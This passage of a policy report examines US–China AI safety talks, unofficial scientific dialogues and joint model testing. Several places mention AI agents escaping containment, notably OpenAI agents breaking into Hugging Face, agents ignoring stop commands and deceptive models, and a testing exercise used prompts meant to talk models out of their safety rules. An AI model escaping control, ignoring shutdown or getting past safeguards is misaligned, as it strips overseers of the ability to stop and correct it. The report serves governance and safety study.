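Bessent raised expectations for the third summit of the year. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, joined by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

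The next day, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The American broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The agreement may well be real, and it fits what Xi has said elsewhere, but the only public evidence for it is Bessent's recollection.

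Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then to "no major military operation" starting without a human being. Suppose a commander approves the launch of a thousand drones in the morning and lets software choose their targets until evening. The first wording seems to forbid this, because the software makes military decisions all day without a human, but the second seems to allow it, because a human launched the operation.

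TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. They also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a military operation, which matters if the concern is AI agents in foreign networks. The understanding is also about who starts an action, but a human who approves the launch of an autonomous system may still be unable to stop it.

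Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever an AI system recommends. He wants concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which he says are still lacking. Diplomats could write half a dozen and ask each side which ones the understanding covers.

Biden's and Xi's diplomats spent a year negotiating a single sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi seem to have reached a far broader understanding in an afternoon, partly because they did so without a written text.

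On his return, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. The American broadcaster NPR could find no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, KJZZ, 2026). In September Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails. The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, so their officials had a few weeks to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

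### Who leads and who comes along

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. This helps because both men are senior enough to make decisions and already know each other. But the Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the other agencies that want to take part.

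The State Department's arms control bureau could run the talks instead, since it already deals with escalation and strategic stability. The Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work for the testing and release of commercial models, where so much money is at stake. It also observes that a government's choice of agency to run the dialogue shows how it views the problem. If trade officials run the talks, AI safety may start to look like something to exchange for concessions on goods such as soybeans.

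Whoever leads will face what the Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the knowledge of how to test advanced models and the authority to give orders belong to different people. The table pairs some of the institutions the Asia Society describes.

| Role | United States | China | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political lead | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Both also handle trade |
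| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry | The Foreign Ministry can't direct the agencies that manage AI |
| Cybersecurity | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Public Security | Some of the knowledge is secret, and each side suspects the other of hacking |
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association | CAISI is an agency; the association is a network that doesn't test models itself |
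| Nuclear risks | Department of Energy | No clear equivalent | The American tests are classified |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. A CAISI expert may therefore be unsure what they are allowed to tell a Chinese colleague.

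Finding a Chinese counterpart is also awkward because one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. The Asia Society would take it as a good sign if Beijing included Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

To avoid another mismatch, the two sides can exchange their delegates' names and job descriptions a few weeks ahead. For each agenda item, each side should bring one official who can decide and one expert who can explain the problem. If either side cannot send both, postponing the item is better than having a generalist read out a position.

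Seniority has to match as well. In July there was a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff. MacCarthy and Schonander worry that he would make a technical exchange political. The Asia Society is more interested in his position above China's internet regulator, because assessments of AI threats would reach Xi quickly through him. For loss of control, this access to Xi seems more important than the risk of politicising the talks, since a warning is of little use if it stops at a deputy minister. A senior figure could open the meeting and leave the technical discussion to the experts.

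### What belongs on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander want talks without negotiation. Each side would explain how it finds and reduces a particular risk, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The first topics would be AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them inside a safe environment, which is directly relevant to the July break-in. They could discuss red lines and limits on releasing models later, once they had built some trust.

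They would exclude several topics from the talks, including Chinese access to the most capable American models, which is politically impossible in Washington. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, but Americans tend to hear this as a request for technology. They also wouldn't press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and change. China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the American government encourages open models at home. This omission matters because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. MacCarthy and Schonander would at least let experts discuss how to make such models more secure.

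The Asia Society also favors starting small, but it expects more in the end than MacCarthy and Schonander, who would not aim even for shared norms. It imagines expert channels for testing, supervised by security and diplomatic officials, and a few confidence-building measures, all taking shape over one to two years. It also wants institutions with enough authority to set risk thresholds and sustain agreements.

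The two proposals also order the risks differently. Both include cyberattacks, but the Asia Society warns that cybersecurity is especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It thinks nuclear and biological risks might be easier to discuss, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Loss of control comes last on its list, as something the talks might reach "in the most optimistic scenario". That was a reasonable guess in early July, but by the end of September Bessent was naming uncontrollable agents as a possible topic.

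Other experts want to go further sooner. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's China centre, proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation.

MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits test methods well, because a laboratory that learns a better way to catch a deceptive model will want to use it whatever the other country does. The approach suits the incident channel less well, because each side has to promise to answer when the other calls. It also can't help a government that would be careful only if it knew its rival was being careful too. Separate groups could work on test methods and on promises, so that a dispute over the wording of a promise doesn't stop engineers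 from comparing tests.

### Keeping chips from taking over

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury was also leading the AI talks, and these were the restrictions most likely to upset them. China threatened countermeasures. Allegations of chip smuggling and the resignation of the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, had already made the subject more sensitive.

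The talks went ahead anyway, and China called them "positive and constructive". This is encouraging, but China's patience may not last. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further restrictions. China would have less reason to be patient with a less accommodating US president.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. So does McGuire, who favors tighter controls and thinks China could still cooperate on safety. China would have to agree to this separation, and its own AI safety framework lists foreign export controls as a risk. Agreeing will be easier for China if it can raise its objections elsewhere. One option is the Board of Trade, which the two governments set up to deal with selected trade issues and which began work in September, according to ABC News'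 *China and the US agree* (2026). The chair of a safety meeting could let each side make one short statement about chips, refer the statements to the board, and return to the safety agenda.

The Americans would have to observe the separation too. If they used the safety talks to try to slow down Chinese models in general, they would confirm the suspicion Sullivan describes, that the talks are a trap. Observing the separation would also mean giving up their most valuable concession, since China wants advanced chips more than it wants test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that loss and reject any deal of chips for safety. They are probably right, given how easily the subject of chips took over the Geneva talks.

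An advance agreement to continue AI safety talks when other talks break down would help. In August 2022 China suspended military and climate talks with the United States because the Speaker of the House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. If China suspended AI talks in a similar dispute, the two governments would lose contact just when they were most likely to mistake a stray AI agent for an attack.

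### How often to meet

So far, the timing of the talks has depended on summits. Eighteen months passed between the Lima and Beijing summits, followed by gaps of four and two months. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as current estimates suggest, it became six to 23 times as long during the 18-month gap. If experts met every three months, it would grow by about 70% at most between meetings.

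MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular meetings, and perhaps a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. A fixed calendar also protects the talks from changes of administration. The Geneva talks depended on a few officials who left with Biden, and there will be another American president in January 2029. Career officials could chair the expert meetings, and each meeting could end by setting the date of the next. A short joint record would show new officials what their predecessors had agreed. If the two sides can't agree on a record, they can exchange their separate notes and mark the differences.

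### What the sceptics expect

Some American critics fear that China will use the talks to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing secures better terms by saying that it is behind. China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration both led to agreements that Washington now thinks disadvantaged American companies. Remler, who attended the Geneva talks, does not oppose talking to China but wants the United States to do so with "clear-eyed expectations".

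Bessent sees no contradiction between talking and competing. In The Straits Times, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials may then wonder what the talks are for. Bessent would presumably say they address the risks that a lead doesn't remove.

Other sceptics expect little from the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for the president to approve the talks. If he is right, the talks could be in danger once China caught up, even though both countries would then have more AI systems that they could lose control of.

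The record gives more reason to expect little from the talks than to fear concessions. In three years, neither side has publicly accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build, and the United States has tightened its chip controls while the talks went on. A stronger objection is that leaders may use the talks as a substitute for precautions at home. Governments can guard against this by asking their own experts, after a year, what they learned from the other side and now use. If the answer is nothing, governments should change the delegation or the agenda before the next summit.

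## Using unofficial dialogue and widening participation

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed for more than a year after Biden left office, but scientists from China and the West kept meeting. In July 2025 a group of them signed a statement in Shanghai on keeping AI under human control. Unofficial dialogue like this can continue when official talks stop, and it can include people whom official talks leave out, such as company engineers and experts from countries without a frontier developer. It is much harder to show that it changes what governments do.

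### How unofficial dialogue is meant to work

Nobody at an unofficial meeting can commit a government, so participants can draft a proposal and rewrite it several times before any diplomat has to defend it.

Suppose an American and a Chinese engineer want to know whether their governments would report any AI agent that keeps running after its operator has ordered it to stop. They draft a paragraph requiring such reports, and each shows it privately to an official at home. The Chinese official objects that it would cover trivial faults, and the American official worries about company secrets. The engineers meet again and add a minimum duration and a confidentiality rule. When the official delegations reach the subject, they have a draft that already addresses both concerns, and neither government has conceded anything.

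Personal trust matters too, because people who have argued for years can often tell a real objection from a set speech. The longest-running unofficial dialogue on AI is probably the one on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were prominent in its early years. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms, which should help with ambiguous words such as *anquan*. The conversations are private, so outsiders can judge the dialogue only by what its participants publish.

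### Tracing an idea to an official text

The nuclear era offers an unusually clear example of a government taking up an idea from an unofficial meeting. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists met in London at one of the Pugwash Conferences, an unofficial forum on nuclear weapons. They proposed sealed, automatic earthquake stations that could help detect underground nuclear tests without foreign staff living on Soviet soil. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations.

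There is strong evidence that the idea spread, because the device was so specific and the letter came only three months later. It is less clear who influenced whom. American experts had discussed unmanned stations a few years earlier, and Soviet scientists rarely made such proposals abroad without approval, so Moscow may have been using the scientists to test an idea it already liked. That would still be a good use of an unofficial meeting. The proposal also had little effect on the treaty. The two governments couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

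AI diplomacy has nothing as clear yet. The most tempting candidate is the phrase "under human control". The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 called on governments and researchers to keep AI systems under human control, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. The official text that closed the World AI Conference in the same city a year later asks states to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026), and Xi used nearly the same words.

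Some scientists also had access to China's leaders. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, privately discussed safety with Chinese officials.

However, a Chinese government committee had already written in its 2021 ethical norms that AI should always remain under human control. That was two years before these scientists first met as a group, so they may have borrowed the phrase from the government. Officials may also mean something different by it than the scientists do. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, one contributor calls the speech his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that it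 shows concern about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of control, which included preserving human judgment. The evidence that the scientists influenced the wording is therefore weak. They may have made officials take an existing phrase more seriously, but no public document shows this.

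It is also unclear whether unofficial dialogue contributed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes an unofficial dialogue on AI in nuclear command that began in 2022, two years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. Experts from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France held four roundtables, and the organisers consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. But governments were discussing the same subject at the same time, and Sullivan's account of the sentence is about official negotiators.

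Organisers could make it easier to judge a dialogue's influence by keeping dated drafts and asking officials two years later which passages they used. Few officials will want to acknowledge publicly that a professor wrote their text, so some answers would have to stay private.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Shanghai meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known unofficial meetings on extreme AI risk. Four scientists started the series in 2023: Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

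The first meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Each meeting has produced a short statement that the participants sign.

| Meeting | Main subject | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Shared understanding of extreme risks | "Uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks |
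| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Loss of human control could be catastrophic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that don't follow human intentions | Governments and researchers should keep AI under human control |
| London, 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | A challenge still ahead |

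Unlike the other statements, the London statement is mainly about cyberattacks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models. The statement mentions loss of control only as one of the problems for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

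The statement came soon after the Mythos announcement, when many governments were worried about cyberattacks. The scientists may have judged that officials would listen to them about cyberattacks, or they may have shared the officials' fear. Either way, they gave loss of control less prominence only weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Unofficial dialogue is supposed to reach difficult subjects before governments do, and it loses much of that advantage if it follows governments' priorities too closely.

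### A wider group in Geneva

Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva, sought a broader mix of people for three meetings it held in 2025 under the title "Track II Diplomacy for AI Global Safety". It organised the first, a dinner in July alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and an institute at Tsinghua University. The second took place at its own Global Ethics Forum and the third in Melbourne.

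Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026) describes the second meeting. Experts, former ministers, parliamentarians and company representatives held two working sessions, one on collective action for safety and the other on how AI affects knowledge and learning. At a dinner afterwards, they met people from 12 diplomatic missions, including those of China, the European Union, South Africa and Bangladesh.

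The experts didn't agree on which risk mattered most. When one participant raised Hinton's warnings about deception and superintelligence, most of the others objected. Several suspected that talk of future superintelligence distracts from surveillance, biased algorithms and the weapons already killing people in Gaza and Ukraine. Much of the discussion was about students who no longer think for themselves.

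But the group came closer to the subject of loss of control when it discussed AI agents. One participant warned that "even small risks can become existential" once agents act on their own, and others described how one agent's error could spread through a network of systems. Several wanted engineers to build a stop button into such systems. This agreement is useful to diplomats because it came from people who mostly rejected the superintelligence argument. Diplomats could win their support for a proposal about agents that ignore a stop command, but probably not for one about human extinction.

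### The Geneva Graduate Institute study

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, examines how forward-looking informal diplomacy with many kinds of participants could reduce catastrophic risks from advancing AI. They define informal diplomacy as flexible channels outside official negotiations that include people other than state representatives. They also ask how this works in Latin America, which has no regional framework for governing AI.

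They combined a review of published work with a survey of 17 experts and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. The people surveyed were technical experts, diplomats, policymakers, academics, and staff of companies, international organisations and civil society groups. Twelve of them worked in advisory roles. The main text does not give the number of interviews and refers readers to an annex for how the experts were selected.

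Ebner and colleagues sorted the answers into conditions for cooperation (such as trust), mechanisms (such as a reporting system) and outcomes. They did not try to prove that one caused another.

| Subject | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Their own region's capacity to prepare for AI risks, from 1 to 10 | 5.41 on average; 5.83 among diplomats; 5.18 among experts from Latin America and Africa |
| Worry about catastrophic AI risk, from 1 to 10 | 82% answered 6 or higher |
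| Severity of "loss of control or malfunctioning" | 59% said high or very high, the lowest ranking of seven risks |
| Academic researchers, from 1 to 5 | 3.67, the highest of any group |
| Companies, from 1 to 5 | 2.54, the lowest of any group |
| Main barriers to cooperation | 67% of answers mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments |

The scores for researchers and companies average ratings of five qualities: trustworthiness, willingness to share safety information, alignment with the public interest, interest in collaboration and initiative. Interviewees attributed their low opinion of companies to the profit motive and the secrecy around AI models. Few people from companies took part, but equally few academics did, and they rated their own group lower than other participants did. This makes it less likely that each group praised itself, though the numbers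 are too small to rule this out.

The experts most often named political priority as the resource their institutions lacked most, followed by legal authority and money. Their most common choice for improving trust was public transparency requirements, ahead of shared technical standards and independent oversight.

They considered cooperation most feasible in training and other capacity-building, incident reporting, and shared risk categories. They considered it least feasible in sharing the details of advanced models and access to computing power. The ranking makes sense because a government can report an incident without revealing how a model works. It also fits what happened after Ebner and colleagues finished their work in the spring of 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, while Chinese access to the best American models remained politically impossible.

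The results on loss of control are harder to use because the survey grouped it with ordinary malfunction, and some interviewees took "lack of control" to mean that voters have no say over AI companies. This combined category ranked sixth of the seven risks when severity and probability were considered together, while military use ranked first. The experts answered before the July break-in and might answer differently now.

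The study had 17 respondents, so one person's answer can change a percentage by about six points. Many respondents skipped the open questions, and the 67% figure is consistent with ten of 15 answers. Ebner and colleagues acknowledge that they reached few women and had great difficulty recruiting African experts, some of whom cancelled at the last minute. The Geneva Graduate Institute's page on *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* names Globethics as the project's partner. Globethics runs unofficial dialogues, so it has an interest in hearing that they help. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about what to try first, but it can't show that informal diplomacy reduces risk.

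### Bringing in companies without letting them set the terms

Ebner and colleagues conclude that diplomacy needs AI companies' technical knowledge, even though experts distrust these companies. They also describe what happens when governments leave decisions to companies. In early 2026, Anthropic refused a US Department of War request to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Many people would welcome the refusal, but the protection depended on one company's decision.

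Ebner and colleagues' most practical recommendation is that companies send the people who build the models, rather than the policy or diplomatic staff they usually send. After the July break-in, for example, a policy director could have promised that OpenAI took security seriously, but an engineer could have explained how the agents got out, how long it took anyone to notice and which safeguard would have stopped them.

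Engineers also have drawbacks. They may own shares in the company, their contracts limit what they can reveal, and they can't make promises on its behalf. Some have never spoken to a diplomat. Ebner and colleagues would use engineers' knowledge to train officials, but not as assurance that the company is safe. They say they found no specific way to get engineers into these meetings. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva*, an earlier student project in partnership with Microsoft, also had difficulty engaging companies in Geneva.

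A few rules could help:

- **The host writes the agenda and sends technical questions in advance.** If only an engineer can answer them, the company has a reason to send one.
- **Rival companies attend together, along with an independent researcher.** Each can then notice when another leaves something out.
- **Companies can correct facts in the draft but can't approve its recommendations.** They leave before the others agree on the text.
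- **Policy staff come to a separate session** if the host wants the company to promise something.
- **The host publishes who paid for the meeting.** Participants can judge for themselves whether this matters.

If companies refuse to attend on these terms, a government with authority over them can ask for the information officially, and other governments can at least tell the public which companies declined.

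Civil society groups have the opposite problem, because the experts rated them highly but thought they had little power. Ebner and colleagues cite proposals for open selection of participants, dedicated funding and a duty for officials to say what they did with each contribution. This duty costs little and would quickly show whether a consultation was genuine. After the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026, Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) complained that even an inclusive forum had "left industry and citizens outside the room".

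### What states without frontier developers can contribute and demand

Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models, but they can still host meetings. According to Electronics Media, Singapore and Canada did so through their UN missions for AI Safety Connect, a series that brings together AI companies, scientists and policymakers. Countries without such companies also have evidence that the leading AI powers don't have. If a foreign AI agent enters a hospital network in Colombia, Colombian officials know what it did, while its developer may not know that it happened.

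In return they can ask for prompt warnings, help with investigating an intrusion, and a say in how incidents are classified. Ambassadors at the Globethics meetings also asked for training, because countries without technical staff can't take much part in writing rules. They can take some encouragement from a Strategic Foresight Group report, presented in ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), which finds that countries as different as India, Brazil, South Africa, China and the United States are adopting increasingly complementary approaches to extreme AI risks. A speaker at an event on that report suggested that countries agree on a register of dangerous incidents, which small states could help maintain.

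These demands carry more weight when neighbouring countries make them together. Ebner and colleagues compare Latin America with the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 and held a high-level policy dialogue on common governance mechanisms in May 2025. Latin America has nothing equivalent. In their survey, 77.8% of the Latin American experts (apparently seven out of nine, judging by the percentages) saw this as a constraint, although one interviewee valued the flexibility.

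The nine interviewees were almost evenly split over whether CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, or the trade bloc Mercosur should lead. Five rated the chance of AI standards converging within two to three years at 2 out of 5, mostly because of political disagreements. Interviewees mentioned elections and ideological divisions. They thought the Santiago Process, which relies on action plans instead of treaties, had made the most practical progress. Ebner and colleagues therefore recommend starting with non-binding principles.

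The comparison favours the African Union, but its evidence on Africa comes mostly from documents, since so few African experts replied. The existence of a strategy doesn't show that governments follow it, and Ebner and colleagues say researchers still need to track how the African Union carries out its plan. Still, a frontier state that wanted to warn African governments about an escaped agent could ask the African Union to pass the message to its 55 members, whereas in Latin America it would have to find the right official in each capital.

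Unofficial dialogue may also be worth less to these countries than its supporters hope. Four of the nine Latin American experts rated its effectiveness at 1 or 2 out of 5, though one interviewee said such conversations had helped officials adjust details of regulation they might otherwise have missed. Coalitions of countries without the technology are also limited in what they can achieve. In 2017, civil society groups and 122 states produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Rules on frontier AI that neither the United States nor China accepts would have the same weakness.

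### How unofficial dialogue fails

Unofficial dialogue often fails because the same people keep attending. Yao signed the first three IDAIS statements and the London one, according to Tsinghua University and the list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Bengio, who helped start IDAIS, also has a leading role in both international reviews of the evidence. Participants who have known each other for a long time trust each other more, but officials then hear fewer independent views. Organisers could replace about a third of the participants each time and invite a serious critic such as Khlaaf. The Globethics meetings suggest that this would make joint statements harder to write, but it would be worthwhile if officials then believed the statements.

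Unofficial dialogues sometimes produce results that nobody in government is waiting for. United Nations University observes that scientists lack clear ways into diplomacy and that their advice rarely arrives when diplomats need it. The university and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface now arrange informal exchanges and briefings for diplomats in Geneva, which should help small missions most. One side can also have better access to its government than the other. Zheng had briefed China's top leaders, while American experts who were close to the Biden administration may have lost much of their access in January 2025. Before agreeing to a meeting, organisers on each side should be able to name the official who will read the outcome.

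Participants may not be free to say what they think. Chinese academics work for state universities, American company staff have signed confidentiality agreements, and anyone may worry about being quoted at home. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. That protects speakers from journalists but not from a colleague who reports to a ministry. A participant who only repeats the official position still shows that the subject is too sensitive to discuss. Organisers can then move to a technical example that nobody needs permission to talk about.

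Critics of talks with China also worry that unofficial participants give the other side a false idea of their government's position. Americans who attend such meetings may favour cooperation more than the officials who decide policy. If several participants told Chinese colleagues that chip controls were a mistake, Beijing might hold out for a concession that Washington never intended to make. Participants can reduce this danger by explaining their government's views before their own, and by briefing officials at home afterwards.

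Finally, meetings can become a substitute for action. At the second of three meetings in the same series that year, one participant told Globethics that there were "too many initiatives and principles, not a lot of actual measures". A dialogue is more likely to be useful if each meeting ends with a small task, such as classifying six past incidents or testing a warning message on a duty officer, and the next one begins by checking whether anyone did it. If no official has asked for anything from the group after two or three meetings, the organisers should find out why before they arrange another.

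## Testing and researching safety together

Scientists from rival countries can try to measure loss of control together as well as talk about it. Negotiators can rely more on results that both sides helped to produce. Joint work also gives officials a way to follow up after a summit. The Asia Society warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

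Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish coordination, where states pursue the same goal in parallel, from collaboration, where they work jointly (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The ministers' statement at Seoul was an example of coordination. The American and British AI institutes collaborated in 2024 when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Rivals will probably have to start with coordination, because few governments would let a rival's officials examine an unreleased model.

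Joint technical work takes four main forms:

| Joint work | What partners exchange | What stays secret | What a partner could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Definitions, sample tasks, scoring rules, software for running tests | The tasks in the real tests | A test of dangerous skills, as a guide for training them |
| Parallel testing of one model | Scores and settings | Each side's own tasks | Knowledge of how to get past the model's safeguards |
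| Shared safety research | Findings, code, sometimes computing time | Unreleased models and commercial designs | A finding that makes AI cheaper or more capable |
| Common standards for developers | Draft texts and examples of good practice | Companies' actual security arrangements | The drafting process, to favour its own companies |

Parallel testing is easiest with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Each institute can run the model on its own computers, so nobody has to hand anything over.

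### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments already test models together through a network they set up in 2024. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 the members changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became its coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports. DSIT, the British technology ministry, says the network will focus on rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI.

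The new name leaves out the word "safety". The China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats similar changes in Washington as a real shift in policy, because "safety" implies a danger that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage over others. "Measurement" implies neither, which may help diplomats, because a government that rejects global governance of AI can still agree to compare measurements.

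The network's first joint exercise was a pilot in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it invented facts that were not in a text it was supposed to rely on. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the testers used two software tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore.

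In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to talk the model out of its rules. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The testers used an AI model to grade the answers, but its grades sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. They also found that some prompts needed to be adapted to the local culture as well as translated.

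In July 2025 the network published an exercise in testing AI agents. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI describes the goal as common best practices for testing agents. The testers were therefore more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored, and the exercise provides little evidence of whether the agents were safe.

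None of these three exercises was mainly about loss of control, although the cybersecurity tasks involved some of the skills an escaping agent would need. All three took place at least a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. The United States helped lead the pilot, but it isn't on the published lists of participants in the other two exercises. Those lists may be incomplete, since UK AISI names nine participating countries for the agents exercise and Japan AISI counts ten. If the United States didn't take part, the network was developing methods for testing agents without the country where many of the leading agents are made.

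### China's place outside the network

China is not a member of the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association is itself only a network, so an invitation would probably have to go to one of its members. The language exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institution from mainland China appears among the participants.

Chinese scientists do write reports with members of the network, most clearly *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Four of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese research institutions. The contributors include staff of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. People from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed. The list of contributors includes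 researchers from several American companies but no US government agency.

Ties between universities are older. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the United States and China collaborate on AI more than those from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The figures stop before 2023, so they are of little use for judging what has happened since relations worsened.

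The network could invite Shanghai AI Lab to one exercise as a guest. Testers could use one American and one Chinese open-weight model, and start with a question that involves no military secrets, such as whether an agent stops on command as reliably in Mandarin as in English.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025 to agree on the most important problems in AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined their suggestions with existing lists from companies, governments and academics. Singapore held another meeting in May 2026, and a new edition with contributors from 13 countries appeared in July.

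The 2026 edition sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and helping society withstand failures. The fourth became a separate area that year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

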